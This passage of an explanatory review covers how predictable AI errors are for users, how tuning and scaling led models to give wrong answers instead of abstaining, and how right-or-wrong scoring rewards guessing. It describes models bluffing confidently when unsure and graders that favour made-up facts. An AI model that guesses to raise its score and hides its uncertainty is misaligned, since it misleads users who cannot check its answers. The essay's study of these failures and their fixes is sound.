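Their participants decided whether objects on a virtual assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Participants could also press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random, so participants couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

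On average, participants did learn. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She worked out that the colour didn't matter only after another mistake with a red one. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Participants earned more when Marvin failed only on, say, red squares than when it also failed on small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

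The researchers then made Marvin's errors partly random. When it failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted a pattern and on no others, participants got better at deciding when to trust it. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, they barely improved, and only about half made the best choice even late in the game.

The payoffs may partly explain this. If Marvin never fails outside the pattern, accepting its advice there earns 4 cents each time. If it fails 15% of the time, accepting earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so participants in that condition had much less to gain by finding the pattern. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

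Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different results for the people using them. This supports the weak claim that predictability is worth having when performance is equal. They also partly support the strong claim. If one model is slightly less accurate but its errors are less random, they advise developers to weigh the lost accuracy against the mistakes users would avoid. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a later paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, argues that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. The same reasoning applies to updates. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a more accurate version can make a team perform worse if it behaves differently from what users have learned to expect.

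The implications for language models are less clear. Marvin's errors depended on a few features that participants could see, such as size and colour, and the participants learned after every decision whether they had chosen well. Requests in ordinary language have no such short list of features, so people have to decide for themselves which similarities between two requests matter. They tend to rely on what they know about other people.

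### Judging AI by what people find hard

If a person can solve a difficult equation, we can usually assume they can add two numbers. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people make the same assumption about AI, a habit the paper calls human projection.

ChatGPT correctly answered 82% of 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. The share of people who got a question wrong was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would. It failed on roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone got right.

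Participants, however, lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of answering a question correctly by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of people who failed it. For a randomly chosen person, they lowered it by 6.5 points. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy question than a hard one, and were more impressed when it succeeded on a hard question than an easy one. Both reactions make sense when judging a person, but they made forecasts about this version of ChatGPT worse.

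In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants many chances to correct such mistakes. The experiment used two types of question, marked by colour. People correctly answered 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI correctly answered 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy questions to a person and the hard ones to the AI. Participants chose between the two 60 times, learning each time whether their pick had succeeded, and then decided who should answer ten more questions of each type.

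When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it both types of question and 55% found the best policy. When the same AI appeared as an impersonal "black box", 15% gave it both types and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the difference fits the theory that people who see the AI do better than humans on hard questions infer that it must also do better on easy ones. The user of Model 2 makes a similar mistake with calculus.

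The mistake did little harm in this case. With 20 questions, the best policy averages 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 when the AI answers everything and 10.1 when people do. Participants who trusted the AI too much still did better than they would have without it.

Projection can also make people use a good system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. All the answers were equally useless, but some were easier to understand as human mistakes. Asked which car seat to buy, for instance, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. (This is the researchers' illustration, not one of Dewey's answers.)

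Participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust in the chatbot, Dewey. When offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so many of these people probably turned down a tool that would have helped them. A model whose rare errors look bizarre may therefore succeed at most of the tasks people give it and still help them less than it could, because they don't use it enough.

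People also project their own views and preferences onto AI, an effect that *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) calls self-projection.

### Does experience correct users' expectations?

Recent experiments suggest that people learn where a model fails, but slowly and incompletely, so the problem in the calculus example may last beyond their first few days with the model.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

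Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. For example, a person might think the assistant has a 50% chance of being right and hold this belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier observations. After one more correct answer, they should raise their estimate by 5 percentage points. At the rate the researchers measured, they would raise it by about 2.6.

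Participants' opinions of the assistant also carried over from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with an estimate of its accuracy 10 points higher began the next one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since people who don't know how a system works can reasonably take good results on one task as some evidence that it is good in general. Such results are still a poor guide to a system that is right 90% of the time on one task and 30% on another. The carry-over matters because participants were more likely to hand over a task when they thought the assistant was accurate. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

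What people can learn depends on what they already know. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people short passages of spoken French with a machine translation into English. For each sentence, participants could keep the translation or give up part of their reward for a professional one. A separate program then used the text they had chosen to answer a question, and participants earned points if the answer was right. To do well, they had to spot the sentence whose mistranslation would lead to a wrong answer.

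People with fluent or intermediate French got better at this over 16 passages. Those with only basic French didn't, and tended to request more professional translations to be safe. Participants were best at noticing surface signs such as an incomplete sentence. They had most trouble with errors related to the topic, although the system was worse at sport than at science. Each group had only 13 to 18 people, and the researchers deliberately chose many passages with serious errors, so people may learn more slowly from an ordinary translator that makes fewer mistakes. Still, the result suggests that experience may not solve the problem for people who don't know the language, who are the ones who most need a translator.

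Users may also have too much to learn about where a system is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which an AI system's knowledge is a set of points scattered along a line of possible tasks. The system is reliable near these points and unreliable in the gaps between them, but users can't see where the points are. More training adds points and shortens the gaps without making them even. If two gaps are 2 and 8 units long, doubling the number of points might reduce them to gaps of 1 and 4, and a random task would still fall in one of the longer gaps 80% of the time.

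Errors therefore become smaller but no easier to locate. Gans shows that learning where a system is reliable can be slow even for a sophisticated user, especially if tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes sharply between similar ones. In his model, helping users see where the system is reliable is most valuable when the system isn't yet good enough to use blindly. He assumes this uneven reliability rather than deriving it from how developers train language models, so his model explains how the problem could persist but isn't evidence that it will.

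Records of real conversations also show little sign of steady learning. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyzed large collections of chatbot logs and found that users did not converge on an expert way of working. It suggests that early experiences shape people's habits, and that they may then never discover what else the chatbot could do for them. The logs don't record what users believed, so some may have had accurate expectations and simply different needs. But chatbot users also lack the reliable feedback that participants had in most of these experiments. Marvin's users knew at once when they had trusted it wrongly, while chatbot users often have to notice errors without help, and frequently don't.

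## Did scaling and human-feedback training make errors harder to foresee?

Users' habits only partly explain why errors are hard to foresee. Scaling and human-feedback training have made language models right more often, but they may also have changed which tasks the models get wrong and how easily users can predict those errors.

The main evidence comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Lexin Zhou is also the first author of *Predictable artificial intelligence*. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The oldest were small versions of GPT-3, and the newest was the 2023 version of GPT-4. Some were raw models, with only the initial training on text. The others also had instruction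 tuning, in some cases followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The questions came from five sets, each with its own measure of how hard a question is for people.

| Task set | What the model had to do | What made a question harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers | More digits to carry |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word | More letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another place | A less well-known place |
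| Science | Answer questions from basic to graduate level | How hard people expect the question to be |
| Transforms | Reorganise information, for example by putting a list in alphabetical order | Longer texts and more changes |

The researchers asked the models the questions in 15 phrasings, collected about 4.2 million answers and scored each as correct, avoidant or incorrect. They also ran two studies with people. In one, participants judged how difficult the questions were, which let the researchers place all five sets of questions on a single scale of human difficulty. In the other, participants read the models' answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

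### Gains on hard questions, errors on easy ones

The models were right more often on questions that people find easy, so human difficulty did help to predict success. Dreyfuss and Raux found almost no such link when they gave ChatGPT a school mathematics test. This may be because a school test covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty, while the anagrams alone ran from a few letters to nearly twenty.

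The models in the study made errors on even the easiest questions, except that GPT-4 came close to making none on the easier science questions. Landymore notes in *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds* that none of the LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest questions right. Yael Moros Daval, one of the researchers, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's press release for the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that there is no "safe zone" in which users can trust the models completely.

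The newer models improved mainly on hard questions, which made difficulty a poorer guide to success. Suppose an old model is right on 80% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and a new model is right on 85% and 60%. If half the questions are easy, accuracy rises from 45% to 72.5%. But the best expected Brier score for a forecaster who knows only whether a question is easy or hard worsens from 0.125 to 0.184. This is because the old model was almost certain to fail a hard question, while the new one has a slightly better than even chance of getting it right.

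This kind of loss can reverse. If a later model answers 99% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones correctly, the same forecaster's score falls to 0.05. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find difficult might shrink. The press release presents the study as evidence that it had not. That was fair for models up to GPT-4, but the study couldn't show whether further progress would shrink the mismatch.

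### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

The second finding is about whether a model avoids the question or gives a wrong answer when it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose *c*, *a* and *i* are the numbers of correct, avoidant and incorrect answers. Of the answers that aren't correct, the share that are wrong rather than avoidant is *i*/(*a* + *i*). The example below uses invented figures for 100 questions.

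| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | *i*/(*a* + *i*) | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% | 40% |
| Tuned | 60 | 5 | 35 | 88% | 37% |

The tuned model is right twice as often as the raw model. When it isn't right, it almost always gives a wrong answer, while the raw model usually doesn't answer. Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in all three model families. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, told *Nature*'s news service.

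The last column shows that an answer from the tuned model is slightly more likely to be right than one from the raw model, even though *i*/(*a* + *i*) has tripled. The ratio measures how often a failure comes with a warning, not how many failures there are or how far to trust an answer the model gives.

Abstaining would still be useful if models did it mostly on the questions they are most likely to get wrong. People tend to decline questions that are beyond them, but the models did not abstain more often as questions got harder.

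That leaves the user to catch the errors, and participants in the second human study often didn't. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that they typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers as right. They did so even though they could say they were unsure. They came close to catching every error only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers take little effort to check.

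Zhou and colleagues argue from these results that there is no level of difficulty at which users can safely rely on a model's answers. People expect errors on hard questions but miss many of them, and errors still occur on easy questions, where people have less reason to look. Among other remedies, the researchers suggest penalising errors on easy questions more heavily in training.

Newer models did improve on the third measure, stability across phrasings. They were less likely to get a question right in one wording and wrong in another. But wording still had some effect at every level of difficulty, and the best wording for hard questions was not always the best for easy ones. A user who chooses a phrasing because it works on hard questions may therefore get worse answers to easy ones.

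### Separating scaling from human-feedback training

OpenAI's later models differ from its earlier ones in both size and tuning, so comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 can't separate their effects on errors. The BLOOM and LLaMA 2 families allow a cleaner test because each model size, six for BLOOM and three for LLaMA 2, comes in a raw and a tuned version. Both versions have the same initial training, so any difference between them must come from the tuning.

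The tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Across the three model families, tuned models were also right more often and more consistent when a question was reworded, but their success matched how hard people found the questions less closely.

Comparing raw models of different sizes isolates the effect of scaling. Larger raw models were right more often, as researchers had long known, but they also gave considerably more wrong answers, because avoidance fell by more than correct answers rose. Scaling and human-feedback training therefore both raised *i*/(*a* + *i*).

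The tuned BLOOM models had only instruction tuning, while the LLaMA 2 chat models also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both became less likely to avoid answering, so training on human preferences can't be the only cause.

### Was the lost caution ever caution?

When asked for the capital of a country, a raw model may produce three more quiz questions or irrelevant text. Zhou and colleagues counted such output as avoidant, along with real statements of ignorance.

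If 45 of the raw model's 50 avoidant answers in the table were irrelevant text and only five amounted to "I don't know", counting only those five would make *i*/(*a* + *i*) 20/25, or 80%, not far below the tuned model's 88%. In that case, tuning would mostly have taught the model to reply in the form of an answer, whether or not it knew one, and would not have taught it to bluff.

A user who asks for the name of a capital city and gets three quiz questions can tell that the model has failed. A fluent wrong answer is harder to spot, so failures have become less visible to users, even if the model could never detect its own limits. The study is better evidence about whether users can spot errors than about whether models can detect their own limits.

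Outside experts raised other doubts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper rigorous but noted that the human participants were not experts. A chemist would probably catch more chemistry errors than they did. But expertise helps little in checking a sum, and many people consult a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to check its answers.

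Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also of the Open University of Catalonia, questioned the choice of tasks. He said that anagrams, additions and geographical questions are particularly difficult for language models, and that few people use the models for such tasks. Anagrams are difficult because a model processes text in fragments rather than letters. His objection weakens any estimate of how often ordinary users meet errors on easy tasks. But the errors are still hard to foresee, because a user who doesn't know about the fragments has no reason to expect a five-letter anagram to be hard.

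The study also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and systems that can use tools. A chatbot that passes sums to a calculator should make few of the addition errors the study found. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before it appeared. By the time it was published, OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Haya Coll tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed.

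Zhou and colleagues answered with dozens of their own examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. In one pair, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but unscrambled "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of responding that they couldn't solve the problem.

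These examples show that the failures still occurred, but not how often. The researchers picked them to illustrate the point and described them as anecdotal. The press release's statement that the problems "remain" in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore rests on much weaker evidence than the study's own findings do. Haya's manual test, which suggests the opposite, has the same weakness.

### Do strong models still fail on easy tasks?

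Later tests, which have mostly examined one part of the study at a time, suggest that the pattern persists only partly. Models that solve very hard problems still fail on some easy ones. On some tasks, their success still loosely tracks how hard people find the problems. But the loss of abstention now varies so much between models that it no longer looks like a general effect of progress.

Models may miss some easy questions because the questions are faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility for 15 older benchmarks. Models had scored around 95% on some of these, and developers tended to blame the remaining errors on bad questions. The researchers gave the questions to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They then corrected wrong answer keys and removed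 ambiguous or contradictory questions.

The developers were partly right, since faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures on most of the benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned-up benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 had a perfect score. One question used a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, a bad idea "because it got full of ink". When asked what "it" refers to, most models failed to choose the coffee.

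Some of these errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Few users would guess this in advance, but the error is easy to predict once someone has found the pattern. A failure on an easy question may therefore be unpredictable only to people who expect models to find the same questions hard that humans do.

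Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found another such pattern by making hard puzzles easy. One well-known puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. The researchers changed the 13 to 15, so that every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

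They made similar edits to 97 puzzles. Models that did well on the originals did poorly on the trivial versions, often because they reused steps from the harder puzzle's solution. The researchers also retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, for instance by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these, so the failures came at least partly from recognising the famous puzzle.

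People who know a riddle well can also miss a small change in it, and few users will ask a model an altered riddle. The result matters more as a counterexample to the rule that a model that can solve the hard version can also solve the easy one.

The same paper tested tasks that are simple but tedious. In short paragraphs, OpenAI's o1 always counted the occurrences of a given letter correctly when it had five attempts at each problem. GPT-4o managed this for 15% of the paragraphs, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 for 5%. But o1's success rate fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in very long passages. Reasoning had moved the point at which errors begin but had not eliminated them. A user has some chance of foreseeing this failure, since people also make more mistakes in longer counts.

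All of these models are now old. The 2026 results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that current models still fail some elementary tasks. Because the test was designed to find such tasks, it can't show how often users encounter these failures, which are probably much rarer than in 2023.

### Does human difficulty still predict success?

Reasoning models may fail on problems where errors make more sense to people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that involve finding the most likely explanation. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing, on problems that at least three-quarters got wrong. After controlling for question length, the correlation between human accuracy and the share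 of models that succeeded was 0.668.

A correlation of 0.668 is a useful signal, but it leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained (0.668² is about 0.45). It also averages over several models, which smooths out each model's particular errors, so the correlation is likely to be weaker for a single model. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, it was 0.53.

Training also seems to affect how closely a model's success tracks human difficulty. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on code deliberately made hard to read. The success of four small reasoning models correlated moderately with human success, at 0.30 to 0.47. For models tuned to follow instructions or write code, the correlation was close to zero. This fits the *Nature* study's finding that tuning weakened the link with human difficulty, and suggests training in reasoning might restore some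 of it. However, the reasoning models had at most about seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

Models have continued to become more consistent across different phrasings of an instruction, but they are still not fully consistent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on groups of ten slightly different instructions, counting a group as a success only if the model followed all ten. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 71.0 on this measure, compared with 57.1 for LLaMA 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size. Even GPT-5, the most consistent model tested, scored 18.3% lower when the wording changed subtly.

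Larger models were usually more consistent across the variations too. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, however, the 14-billion-parameter model was more consistent than the 32-billion-parameter one, although it followed fewer of the original instructions.

### Do models still answer when they don't know?

The most direct follow-up on abstention is *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 questions that only a specialist in fields such as law, health or software should be able to answer. They told the models that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong. The test's "hallucination rate" is *i*/(*a* + *i*) with partially correct answers added to the denominator.

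GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, answered 16% correctly but gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. That works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and 22 for Haiku.

Because Haiku abstained more often, its user sees far fewer errors. But excluding partial answers, the answers each model gave were right about equally often, 44% of the time for GPT-5 and 42% for Haiku. Neither model is much use on questions this hard to a user who can't check the answers.

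Among the models whose size is public, larger ones knew more, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. *PhantomBench* (2026) found something similar by asking models about concepts that don't exist, so any confident explanation was invented. In the Qwen3 family, models generally got better at recognising that a concept didn't exist up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model was suddenly worse, as was the largest Llama 3 model, and in some cases they invented more than the smallest versions did. These results cover only two families, and the sudden increase appears only in the largest model of each, so the cause could be a difference in training rather than size.

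In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) makes the stronger claim that larger models start their responses with a smaller gap in knowledge, but that the gap grows faster as the response goes on because one fabrication leads to another. He measures the gap by comparing the probability a model gives each fragment of its response with the probability a stronger model gives it.

He splits the squared disagreement between the two models into the square of its average and its variance. The model's own uncertainty enters only the squared average, so it does not directly indicate the variance. The variance grew from 31% to 49% of the total as model size rose from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. If the same holds for much larger models, their long answers could become harder to check using the models' own uncertainty, even as their opening sentences improve. However, his measure of reliability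 compares two models' probabilities and does not count the errors that users would find.

Models of similar size and knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave an acceptable description of 38.8% of the people, places and things they were asked about. Llama invented a description in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%. So when they failed to give an acceptable description, Llama invented one about 49% of the time and Gemma about 96% of the time (*i*/(*a* + *i*)). GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which limits how useful they are.

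Models from the same developers can seem too ready to answer on another test. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65–68% of questions on Islamic law correctly and abstained on fewer than 4%. Fewer than 15% of their answers were simply wrong, and many of the rest were partly right. A partly right answer is hard to place in the *Nature* study's three categories, and it may mislead a person who wants a ruling as much as a wrong one would.

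Models may also be better at detecting missing information in a question than gaps in their own knowledge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave five models clear, complete factual questions. They answered 98.3% of them and were wrong on 38.5%, so *i*/(*a* + *i*) was about 96%. When the researchers removed the part that identified what each question was about, 33.7% of responses were requests for clarification. These requests did little to prevent errors. The share of wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%, while the share of correct ones fell from 59.9% to 31.8%.

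The newest results are strong evidence that more capable models need not abstain less. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of Artificial Analysis' test in use in December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a hallucination rate of 4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version. The questions have since changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change in questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the next lowest rate, at 8%.

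Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, answering 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is a low error rate by the standards of 2023, but when the model doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one a little over half the time instead of warning the user.

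## Why does training favour a guess over "I don't know"?

Most scores developers try to raise give no credit for answering "I don't know". A model trained to maximise such a score will guess when it is unsure, so its users lose a warning they could have acted on. Training can also weaken the model's own signal of which answers are doubtful.

### Calibration before and after human-feedback training

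OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early measurement of this second effect. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and compared the probability it assigned to each of the four options with how often options given that probability were right.

Researchers usually summarise such a comparison with the expected calibration error. They group forecasts of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. GPT-4's probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average before human-feedback training (an error of 0.007) and by about seven points afterwards (0.074).

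Seven points may understate the problem, because a user sees only the option the model picks. If the model gives its top option a probability of 95% but is right only 80% of the time, that probability is off by 15 points. The other three options together get 5% of the probability but are right 20% of the time, so each is off by about 5 points. The average error over all four is 7.5 points, half the error on the answer the model gave.

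The later training, which used human feedback, also improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before this training and much better after it.

Most users never see these probabilities, and a model's stated confidence may be more accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that models trained with human feedback are better calibrated in words than in their probabilities. The damage also seems partly repairable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the worst calibration in models trained with direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on people's preferences. Further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced the error.

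### Where the wrong answers come from

Even a well-calibrated model gives wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many of them to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from a large body of text, but no rule predicts a person's birthday. If the text never mentions it, the model has no basis for preferring the right date to the 364 wrong ones.

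Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up later will probably be new to the model. After initial training alone, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for judging how much of a population a sample has missed.

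Their more general result connects producing false statements with failing to recognise them. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each one more than a certain probability. Then:

model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid responses to a question divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures the model's miscalibration at that threshold. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. If the sorting goes wrong 10% of the time and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 19.5% of its responses must be errors.

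Wrong answers are still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer from a fixed list of facts, use a calculator for sums and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Initial training rewards imitating the training text, which such a system would do poorly, but later training has a different purpose and could teach a model to abstain.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Later training often fails to teach models to say "I don't know" because the usual scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model picks a birthday at random.

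The gain is larger on multiple-choice tests. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions with four options each. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second picks at random on those 40 and scores about 70, with about 30 wrong answers. The second ranks higher on a leaderboard, although its extra points come from chance and it doesn't tell its user which answers were guesses.

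Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

A benchmark affects models when developers choose training methods and model versions that score well on it. It doesn't train a model by itself, as *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post on the paper, acknowledges. Training can also reward guessing directly. Damani and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards a correct answer with 1 and everything else with 0, the same rule that favours guessing on a test.

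Kalai and colleagues support this explanation with an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks. They did not run an experiment showing that a change in scoring changes how a model behaves. Their explanation does fit how readily models guess, even when told not to. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

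Giving models access to a search engine reduces the number of facts they lack but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

### What should a wrong answer cost?

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect:

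*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A tester who wants models to answer only above a confidence threshold *t* should therefore set *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a slip, since their own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay from 67%.)

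The American SAT once deducted points for wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues propose two less familiar steps: stating the confidence threshold in each question and using the new scoring in the main benchmarks. They think a few separate hallucination tests would do little while hundreds of other tests still rewarded guesses.

Stating the confidence threshold in each question matters because, if the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, the test favours whichever model happens to have the right degree of caution. When the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every threshold by answering freely at 0% and selectively at 90%. Testers can also ask the same questions at several thresholds to check whether the model abstains when its chance of being right is too low. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An advantage of this check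 is that the model never has to state a percentage.

A penalty can't help much if the model's confidence is wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some type of question but its internal confidence is 95%. With a threshold of 75%, it will keep answering and lose an average of 0.2 points per answer. These losses could teach it to be more cautious if developers used the penalty as a training reward, but on a test they would only reveal the problem.

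The scheme also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout. A failed attempt is also not always worse than none. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up factual information, but that attempts which might not work can be useful when a model is writing code.

### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI illustrates the problem with the results of two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model can answer each question correctly, answer it incorrectly or decline to answer.

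| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time (22 out of 48), compared with 24% for o4-mini (24 out of 99).

o4-mini gave two more right answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 49 more wrong ones. It would therefore score higher only if a wrong answer lost less than about 1/25 of the points a right one gained. If each right answer gained one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question, although it might have abstained more if the questions had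 stated a penalty.

The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out, but not what made the newer model more cautious, since the two models differ in many ways. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggests that reasoning may help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly. But o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model, almost never abstained.

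### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tested a different solution. They trained a model to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

reward for a wrong answer = −*q*²

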